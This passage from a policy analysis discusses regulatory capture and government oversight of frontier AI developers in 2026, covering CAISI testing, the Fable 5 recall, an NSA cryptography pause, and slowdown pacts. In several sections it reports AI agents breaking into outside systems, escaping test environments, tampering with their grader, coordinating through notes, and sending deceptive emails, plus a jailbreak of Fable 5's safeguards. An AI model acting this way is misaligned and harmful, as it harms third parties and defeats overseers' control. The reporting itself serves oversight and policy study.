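All these studies measure influence imperfectly, and most measure only what firms spend. Companies often spend heavily because they are in trouble. McCarty and Shahshahani found that agriculture spent less on lobbying than any other sector, although the farm lobby is reputed to be very powerful, and suggested that the sector may face too little opposition to need to spend more. AT&T's 1953 memorandum to the Defense Department cost almost nothing, and the Bell bill did not become law despite the company's expensive campaign for it.

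Some spending is also missing from the data. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power* notes that much lobbying goes unreported and that firms often channel money through trade associations. Amazon probably did much of its sales tax lobbying in state capitals, which federal records don't cover. The totals exclude jobs for former officials and the influence a company has because the government depends on it.

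Large firms can also offset each other's political influence. About half of all manufactured goods go to other producers, who want low prices, while the firms that make the goods want tariffs. *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy*, a study of more than 40 countries, found that this kind of opposition helps determine trade policy. But rivalry doesn't limit firms' influence on issues where they agree, and on most bills only one or two organizations report any lobbying. AI developers might fight one another over rules for open-weight models while all opposing stricter liability for accidents.

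The merger result is harder to interpret because Cowgill and colleagues' model assumes that both firms want the same regulation. If a market leader bought a challenger that had been lobbying against it, their combined spending could fall while the leader's influence grew. The regulator would then be worse off even though lobbying had fallen.

A few studies measure political results instead of spending. Katic and Mizruchi (2025), in *Enemy of the (democratic) state*, describe an older study of 35 American industries by Esty and Caves, in which more concentrated industries were more successful at passing or blocking bills in Congress. They also describe a dispute over whether concentration lowered corporate taxes, in which a later study failed to reproduce the original finding. In their own study of 120 countries from 1988 to 2010, they find less democracy where economic power was more concentrated.

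The causation could run the other way, since a government that faces little opposition can give its allies control of markets. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026), a study of Hungarian firms, offers suggestive evidence of this. Regulatory privileges for connected groups made several industries more concentrated, which let the dominant firms raise prices. The study attributes this partly to an unusual concentration of political power, so the effect may be weaker in countries with stronger checks on government. Neither study measures how well a safety regulator does its job.

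### What it takes to prove capture

If spending can't show that an industry has captured its regulator, something else has to. Daniel Carpenter, who had studied the FDA's review deadlines, and the historian David Moss proposed a standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection that they edited. They thought that people made the accusation too easily, often on no better evidence than that a rule had helped the industry. A rule can help an industry and the public at once. Under their standard, a critic has to do three things:

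1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could contradict.
2. Show that policy moved away from that and toward what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring this about and did enough that it plausibly caused the change.

Few of these histories pass the tests easily. AT&T clearly acted to end the 1949 antitrust case, but its defense work makes it harder to say what the public interest required. The DEA's neglect of its own sales data fails the third test, because nobody has shown that wholesalers caused it. The weaker capital rules of 2026 followed years of bank lobbying, but they also followed an election that might have produced them anyway.

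Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, where industry influence makes a rule less useful but still better than nothing. Weak capture is a reason to repair a regulator, though people who cite Stigler often go straight from evidence of influence to a case for deregulation. Even if the FDA's fee deadlines led to some unsafe approvals, hardly anyone would conclude that drug companies should be free to sell untested medicines.

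The standard will miss some real capture. Officials who have come to share an industry's outlook may give it what it wants without being asked, leaving no evidence that the industry acted. In the same book, the law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. A charge that fails the test is therefore unproven but may still be true.

### Safeguards

The evidence on how to prevent capture comes mostly from case studies, so it is weaker than the evidence on lobbying. One safeguard is to pay someone to argue for the public. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz examined programs of this kind in American insurance regulation. In Texas, for example, a separate state office, the Office of Public Insurance Counsel, represents policyholders before the regulator. Its specialists can question an insurer's figures, which an ordinary customer could not do. This addresses Olson's problem, because the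 taxpayer covers a cost that no single policyholder would bear. The FDA's fee negotiations with drug companies include no such advocate.

Outside review is another safeguard against capture. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, also law professors, argue that the White House office that reviews federal rules is harder to capture than a single agency because it deals with many industries and none dominates its work. They want it to review failures to act as well as new rules, which might have caught the DEA's inactivity. But the office answers to the president, so it offers little protection against an industry that has the president's support. Courts are more independent, as the Hush-A-Phone ruling and Judge Greene's review of the AT&T settlement showed.

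Nolan McCarty argued in the Carpenter and Moss collection that regulatory capture becomes more likely when a subject is so complex that only the industry understands it. A government can respond by building its own expertise, which is expensive and slow, or by choosing rules that require less of it. The FCC took the second approach with its technical standard for telephones. Such rules work only when someone can specify what a safe product must do, and nobody yet knows how to do that completely for frontier AI models.

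## Government testing of frontier models, 2024 to 2026

Governments have responded to the complexity of frontier AI mainly by building their own expertise. The United States and Britain each have a laboratory that tests models, so officials don't have to rely on developers' claims about what their models can do. Neither laboratory could test the models of hundreds of developers, but so far there have been only a few.

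### Agreements with five companies

In the United States, frontier models are tested by the Commerce Department's CAISI, which began as the AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. CAISI announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first agreements.

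Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters block others. A tester who sees only the finished product can learn how well the safeguards work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

The FCC had to work from AT&T's accounts, whereas CAISI can run the models itself. The clearest benefit of concentration in AI so far is that five agreements were enough to cover every company that Goldstein and Salib place at the leading edge.

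One weakness of the agreements is that all five companies signed them voluntarily. NIST said the agreements would drive "voluntary product improvements" and mentioned no power to delay a release. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and Chris Fall took over. People who know how to test a frontier model have often worked for a frontier developer, so the government has to hire from the industry it oversees or manage without them.

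### The June order

President Trump planned to sign a broader order on AI testing on May 21, 2026, but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the postponement followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives. Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It cut the period in which the government could examine a model from 90 days to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls this "a minor win for the tech industry" and notes that the order otherwise resembled earlier drafts, including parts the industry had complained about.

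Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture give a mixed result here. Policy moved toward what the industry wanted, and executives apparently acted to bring that about. But nobody has shown that the public interest requires 90 days rather than 30, so the first test, which depends on defining the public interest, is hard to apply.

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in three steps:

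1. Officials develop classified benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together.

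The order places the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release that news reports usually cite. Under its terms, this section of the order can't be read as permission for a mandatory licensing system. Unlike a drug company, a developer that submits a model doesn't have to wait for an answer.

The primary sources don't fully support reports that the leading labs helped to set the thresholds that will apply to them. The order gives the decision on thresholds to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials, and lists no company among those to consult. But it tells the government to design the voluntary review "with AI developers". Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks on the approach reflected in the order. It also offered evaluations and tools that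 officials could apply to the whole field. Because the benchmarks are secret, outsiders can't tell how much the companies contributed to them.

Anthropic also promised to support government testing with its own staff and a "significant compute allocation." This support resembles the fees that drug companies pay toward the FDA's reviews, except that Congress sets the rules for those fees and the FDA publishes the amounts. A laboratory that runs its tests on a developer's computers has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

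### The recall of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could also use compulsion. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the company received an export control directive barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes clear that the government did not order a worldwide shutdown, although the directive had that effect.

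Executive Order 14409 didn't prevent this, because its statement about licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the method had only led Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

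Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. This outcome fits both Anthropic's claim that the danger was small and the view that pressure produced a useful fix. Outsiders can't easily judge these explanations because the government's letter gave no details and the fullest technical account comes from the company.

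The episode is evidence that frontier developers are not yet too big to punish. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the government needed only one letter to make the company withdraw it. Prosecutors never risked anything so disruptive with HSBC. Still, Anthropic kept selling its other models and was offering both new ones again within three weeks, so it suffered much less than a bank would from losing its license.

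Amazon, which raised the alarm, sells access to Anthropic's models and makes its own. As in the AT&T case, the government got important evidence from a business partner and competitor of the company it was overseeing. A merged national project would remove that source of information.

OpenAI had a milder experience. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes an "ad hoc regulatory environment" and reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, though "approve" is an unusual word for a voluntary system. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

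### Rules that the public can't read

On August 4, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia met officials at the White House to go over the framework the June order had called for. The administration said it had no plans to publish the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

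Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. A mix of administration officials will run the reviews. Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended the meeting where officials discussed the framework, while Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were there. Four days' notice of a vague rule does little to help a small company, and companies that weren't at the meeting can't prepare for a rule they haven't seen.

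Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the largest labs. This is close to what Stigler would expect, since a review can help the firms that pass it even if nobody designed it to. But the framework excludes open-weight models, which spares companies trying to catch up from a review, so it may help some of the leaders' rivals too.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published benchmark for cyberattacks could give attackers ideas, and a developer could train its model to do well on it. Neither reason applies to the list of companies taking part, the definition of a covered model or the number of models the government has held back. Congress and outside researchers need that information to judge whether the reviews are working. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, argued that oversight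 should happen where people can see and question it.

The timing of the reviews may matter more than the secrecy. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. But in July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face incident to early May, when AI agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another and sharing ways to break into systems. A review in the last 30 days before release would come too late to catch this behavior.

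During the review, the framework would reportedly limit how much access a developer's own employees have to the model. This restriction would last up to a month and would apply only to a model that was already nearly finished.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman explain in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that the British government chose to monitor frontier AI without regulating its development. The government elected in 2024 promised regulation but had not introduced it when they were writing. They also note that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry and the EU's market power. The institute therefore depends on developers' consent, which it has often received. For example, it worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

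Government tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. Testing without safeguards reveals more about a model but is also more dangerous. The institute disclosed what had happened and began building tighter controls.

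The European Commission has legal powers that the British institute lacks. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the technology news site The Next Web. Three percent of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue, so the power to restrict sales is probably the stronger threat.

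By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after they disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can police a finished model but not the experiments that have caused most of the known break-ins.

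### The pause in cryptography research

Encryption protects bank payments, messages and software updates with mathematical problems that no one can solve in a reasonable time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, described two attacks that researchers had found with the company's model Mythos Preview. One weakened a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other attacked a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

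*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google later told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. It also sent the request to a third company. The New York Times reported the request on December 3, some weeks after the NSA made it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google had nearly halted its cryptography research in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since at least October (Geo News,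 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) neither confirmed nor denied a pause. The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and promptly told the government. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards so that their models wouldn't help develop new attacks. They also argued against a long halt, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

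Having few firms made this easier. The government could raise the matter privately with three companies, and they kept it secret for months. Because all three paused, none lost ground to the other two. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. It seems unlikely that 60 companies would have kept the secret that long, and even less likely that they would all have stopped work.

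But the NSA learned about the problem because the companies reported it. The agency also breaks codes, so it may want to use a weakness before anyone repairs it. According to Geo News, it is considering requiring companies to show it significant findings first, and requiring security clearances for sensitive work. One of the two Reuters sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own research, which would bar them from seeing it. In this case, the NSA did press for repairs. On December 2 it publicly urged a quick move to post-quantum encryption, sooner than the companies had expected.

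VandeHei compares the NSA's broader work on unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of those models. Overall, VandeHei thinks the government's handling of the encryption problem looks smart and proactive. The NSA's expertise also makes it less dependent on the labs. But outsiders can't tell whether the government had good reasons for rejecting those models, or whether it treated every company alike.

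The pause is also useful only for a short time. One of the Reuters sources said it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The 90-day figure describes models' general ability, not research in cryptography, so it doesn't mean that a Chinese lab will find the same weaknesses within 90 days. But the NSA's warning revealed to every capable lab that there were weaknesses to find.

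### Supervision tailored to each developer

A regulator overseeing five developers can set conditions for each, but with hundreds it has to write one rule for all of them because it can't study them individually. Separate conditions suit frontier AI, where nobody can yet write a complete standard for a safe model and each company uses different safeguards. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Under such a system, the law might require a developer to keep its model from helping with serious cyberattacks and to show how it does so. The regulator could then demand changes as the technology develops.

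The repair of Fable 5 went roughly as follows: officials raised a specific fault, Anthropic built a filter for it, and CAISI tested the filter. The episode shows the danger of tailored supervision, because the government recalled Anthropic's model over an ability that competitors' models apparently shared. Bank examiners also tailor their demands, and Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed. Tailored supervision works only if the supervisor insists that companies fix the problems it finds.

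Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a private form of oversight in which frontier developers must insure against catastrophes. A developer that could cause more damage than it can pay for has too little reason to be careful. If it has assets of $50 billion, for example, a $500 billion accident costs it no more than a $50 billion one. An insurer would have its own money at risk, so it would have reason to inspect developers, charge more for risky conduct and refuse to cover the worst.

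Insurance also makes a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and conditions increase care by more than the coverage reduces it. Trout argues that this is most likely with a single specialized insurer that covers a few major developers, because competing insurers may underprice risk to win customers. Trout thinks the best form would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and would bar developers from using "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they cover.

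A mutual could help with joint action. If four members split its costs equally and one caused a $20 billion loss that the mutual covered in full, the other three would pay $15 billion. Each member would therefore have a strong reason to watch the others. But the developers would also own their overseer, which is an obvious route to capture, and they might hide information from rivals on the same board. Trout acknowledges that the arrangement is unlikely to arise without a government mandate. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research.

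### What happens when the weights are public

Testing, recalls and insurance for a few companies depend on each developer keeping control of its model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that it or its partners operated. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model this way because users have their own copies, and they can also remove its safeguards. When the government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, Kimi K2.7 remained available, although according to Anthropic's tests it could reproduce the exploit that had caused the alarm.

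The August framework reportedly excludes all open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worry Washington most. One reason is that the American government can't make a Chinese company submit a model for review. But the framework could have included American open-weight developers. Nolan found that some companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did.

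Once an open-weight model is public, government testers can examine it without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the model is nearly impossible to withdraw. Tests of closed models remain valuable because they show officials which abilities are likely to become publicly available a few months later.

Officials can use that time to strengthen defenses. The June order told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cybersecurity tools, including access to covered frontier models where appropriate. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027. A rural hospital with a small IT department will probably need longer. By then, open-weight models may be able to do much of what the NSA asked three companies to stop doing.

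## The 2026 slowdown proposal, the White House accord and antitrust law

The pause in cryptography research started with a request from the NSA. In the same months, the frontier developers were debating a much bigger step, an agreement to slow down AI development. That debate was a good chance to see whether having few firms makes joint action easier.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, called on all AI labs to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because no lab was confident the others would follow. By June 2026 Anthropic had said publicly that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, employees of frontier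 developers took up the idea in an open letter about "pacing the frontier".

### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive used the same phrase on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

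He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show how a dangerous AI might behave, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
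2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei said that the second step would need government support because some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies stop training models.

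Amodei also had a commercial interest in a coordinated slowdown, because a company in the lead loses the least when everyone slows down together. He wrote that such a slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and was about to sell shares to the public.

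According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, both responded favorably at first. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that on September 21 OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI. A common standard is easier for a company to accept than a limit on speed, because a developer that meets the standard can still develop AI as fast as it likes.

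### The accord of September 29

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that President Trump now prefers for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. The accord takes up a single page, plus a page of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

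1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

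Large banks have had most of these arrangements for years. The accord's emphasis on fixing problems is sensible, given the record of bank supervision, but the company's own board has the final say. If the company also picks and pays its outside auditor, as Credit Suisse did, nobody involved is independent of the company.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The accord allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The SEC's voluntary program for investment banks was stronger because it had a supervisor who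 could inspect the firms and a capital rule that the firms wanted to keep.

Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, and Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, are not among the six signatories. No Chinese developer signed, so the accord does not cover Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. Nvidia signed, although it mainly sells chips and little in the four layers applies to a chip seller.

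The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI, the subject that started the discussion. It does include a version of Amodei's outside evaluators and a promise to meet regularly on safety standards. Having few firms clearly made agreement easy, since only six people had to sign, but they agreed on the measures that constrained them least. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, doubts that companies left to themselves will make decisions in the public interest.

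### Anthropic delays a training run

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. He also announced that Anthropic had on its own delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted it.

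Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that initially sets this period at 60 to 90 days and lets an agency lengthen it.

The delay seems to have set Anthropic back more than it helped the rest of the world. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival is three months, six weeks is half of that lead. But the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI will develop, estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this is probably a slight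 underestimate. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and better methods then make up for most of the lost time.

By the same modeling, the waiting period has a larger effect. A 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, imposed on every improvement from January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, but the general pattern makes sense because a rule that applies to every new model causes repeated delays, unlike a single late start.

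Lifland thinks all of this falls far short. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would require an international deal. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong repost of the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators should be able to settle this if Anthropic lets them publish what they see.

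### When rivals keep a bargain

A company that slows down alone bears all the losses and gets little in return, so it has good reason to want a pact. Economists have a simple model of when rivals will keep one. Suppose n equal firms share a gain G in each period that all of them keep the pact, so each receives G/n. For a slowdown, the gain would be the money they save by not racing and the lower risk of an accident that hurts them all. A firm that cheats takes all of G once, after which the pact collapses and no firm gains anything more from it.

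Let δ be the value that a firm puts today on a dollar it will receive next period. Keeping the pact forever is worth

G/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = G / (n(1 − δ)),

and cheating is worth G. The firm therefore keeps its word if 1 / (n(1 − δ)) is at least 1, which means that δ must be at least 1 − 1/n. Three firms need to value the next period at two-thirds of the present one or more. Six firms need five-sixths, and 60 firms need more than 98 percent.

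Suppose the gain is $6 billion a year and δ is 0.8. With three firms, each earns $2 billion a year from the pact, a stream worth $10 billion, which is more than the $6 billion it could get by cheating. With six, each earns $1 billion a year, a stream worth $5 billion, so each would do better to cheat.

The length of a "period", meaning the time a cheater has before the others find out and respond, matters as much as the number of firms. If firms value next year at 80 percent of this year and cheating stays hidden for a year, then in the model, a pact can hold with at most five firms. If cheating comes to light within three months, firms discount the future by only about 5 percent over that time, and the pact can hold with as many as 18. Good inspection can therefore partly replace concentration.

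In laboratory experiments, the number of firms also matters, and more sharply than the formula suggests. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had volunteers play rival firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce against the same opponents. Everyone in a group would have earned more if they had all held back production. Pairs sometimes managed this. Groups of three mostly produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that each maximize their own profit, and groups of four or five did not hold back at all.

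These results cover players who had to cooperate without talking. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Miguel Fonseca and Normann let some groups communicate. Talking raised profits for groups of every size, from two to eight, and it helped the middle-sized groups most. If that carries over to companies, three to six frontier developers is about the number that would have trouble cooperating silently but might succeed if they could talk. The experiments are a weak guide to companies worth a trillion dollars, because the players were student volunteers playing for small sums, and none could win the whole game by cheating in one round.

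### Inspectors without the law behind them

A pact depends on catching cheaters quickly, which makes Amodei's embedded evaluators important. In his essay, he calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace and cites bank supervision as a precedent. Karpf objects that supervisors sit inside banks only because the government requires it and backs the requirement with the threat of heavy fines, and that monitoring doesn't work without that requirement and threat.

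Karpf's other objection concerns pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and top engineers earn far more. Karpf argues that evaluators would not be independent if the company or its investors paid them at that level, but would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside its staff. Karpf sees a closer parallel in Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges on METR, the nonprofit that Amodei names as a possible evaluator. In Gyges's view, METR is short of staff, and Anthropic could take back any authority it has.

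Karpf is right that oversight should be compulsory, because a company that has volunteered can end the arrangement as soon as the reports become embarrassing. The SEC's program had the same weakness. But the history of bank examiners is less encouraging than Karpf implies. The New York Fed's examiners had legal authority and still became deferential, and a government salary widens the pay gap. The money problem therefore applies to any overseer who works inside a very rich company, whoever sent them.

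Outside evaluators can find things out without legal powers. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, and Amodei relied on it for his account of how the agents behaved. His November essay partly answers Karpf's complaint by asking Congress to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. It would still matter a great deal who chose and paid those evaluators.

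### When a lead lasts

The cooperation result depends on an assumption that may not hold for AI. In the model, a cheater enjoys one good period and then loses everything the pact had provided. Suppose instead that cheating gives it a lasting lead, so that it keeps a share λ of the gain in every later period. Cheating is then worth

G + λG × δ/(1 − δ),

and the pact holds only if δ is at least (1 − 1/n) / (1 − λ). With three firms and a λ of one-sixth, the requirement rises from 0.67 to 0.8. With a λ of one-third, it rises to 1, which no firm that discounts the future at all can meet.

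Each of the three firms was earning $2 billion a year under the pact. If one can make $6 billion by cheating this year and still count on $2 billion in every later year, it loses nothing by cheating, and the others have no punishment to threaten it with. If it can count on more than $2 billion in each later year, then the more it values future profits, the more it wants to cheat.

The dispute over whether a slowdown pact can work is therefore in large part about whether leads in AI last. Goldstein and Salib's point that following costs less than leading suggests they don't, as does the short lag of open-weight models behind the frontier. Recursive self-improvement could change this, because the developer with the best model would also have the best tool for building the next one. On this reasoning, a pact is easier to make before self-improvement takes hold than afterward, when developers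 would need it more.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race. Several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. Safety precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to the others.

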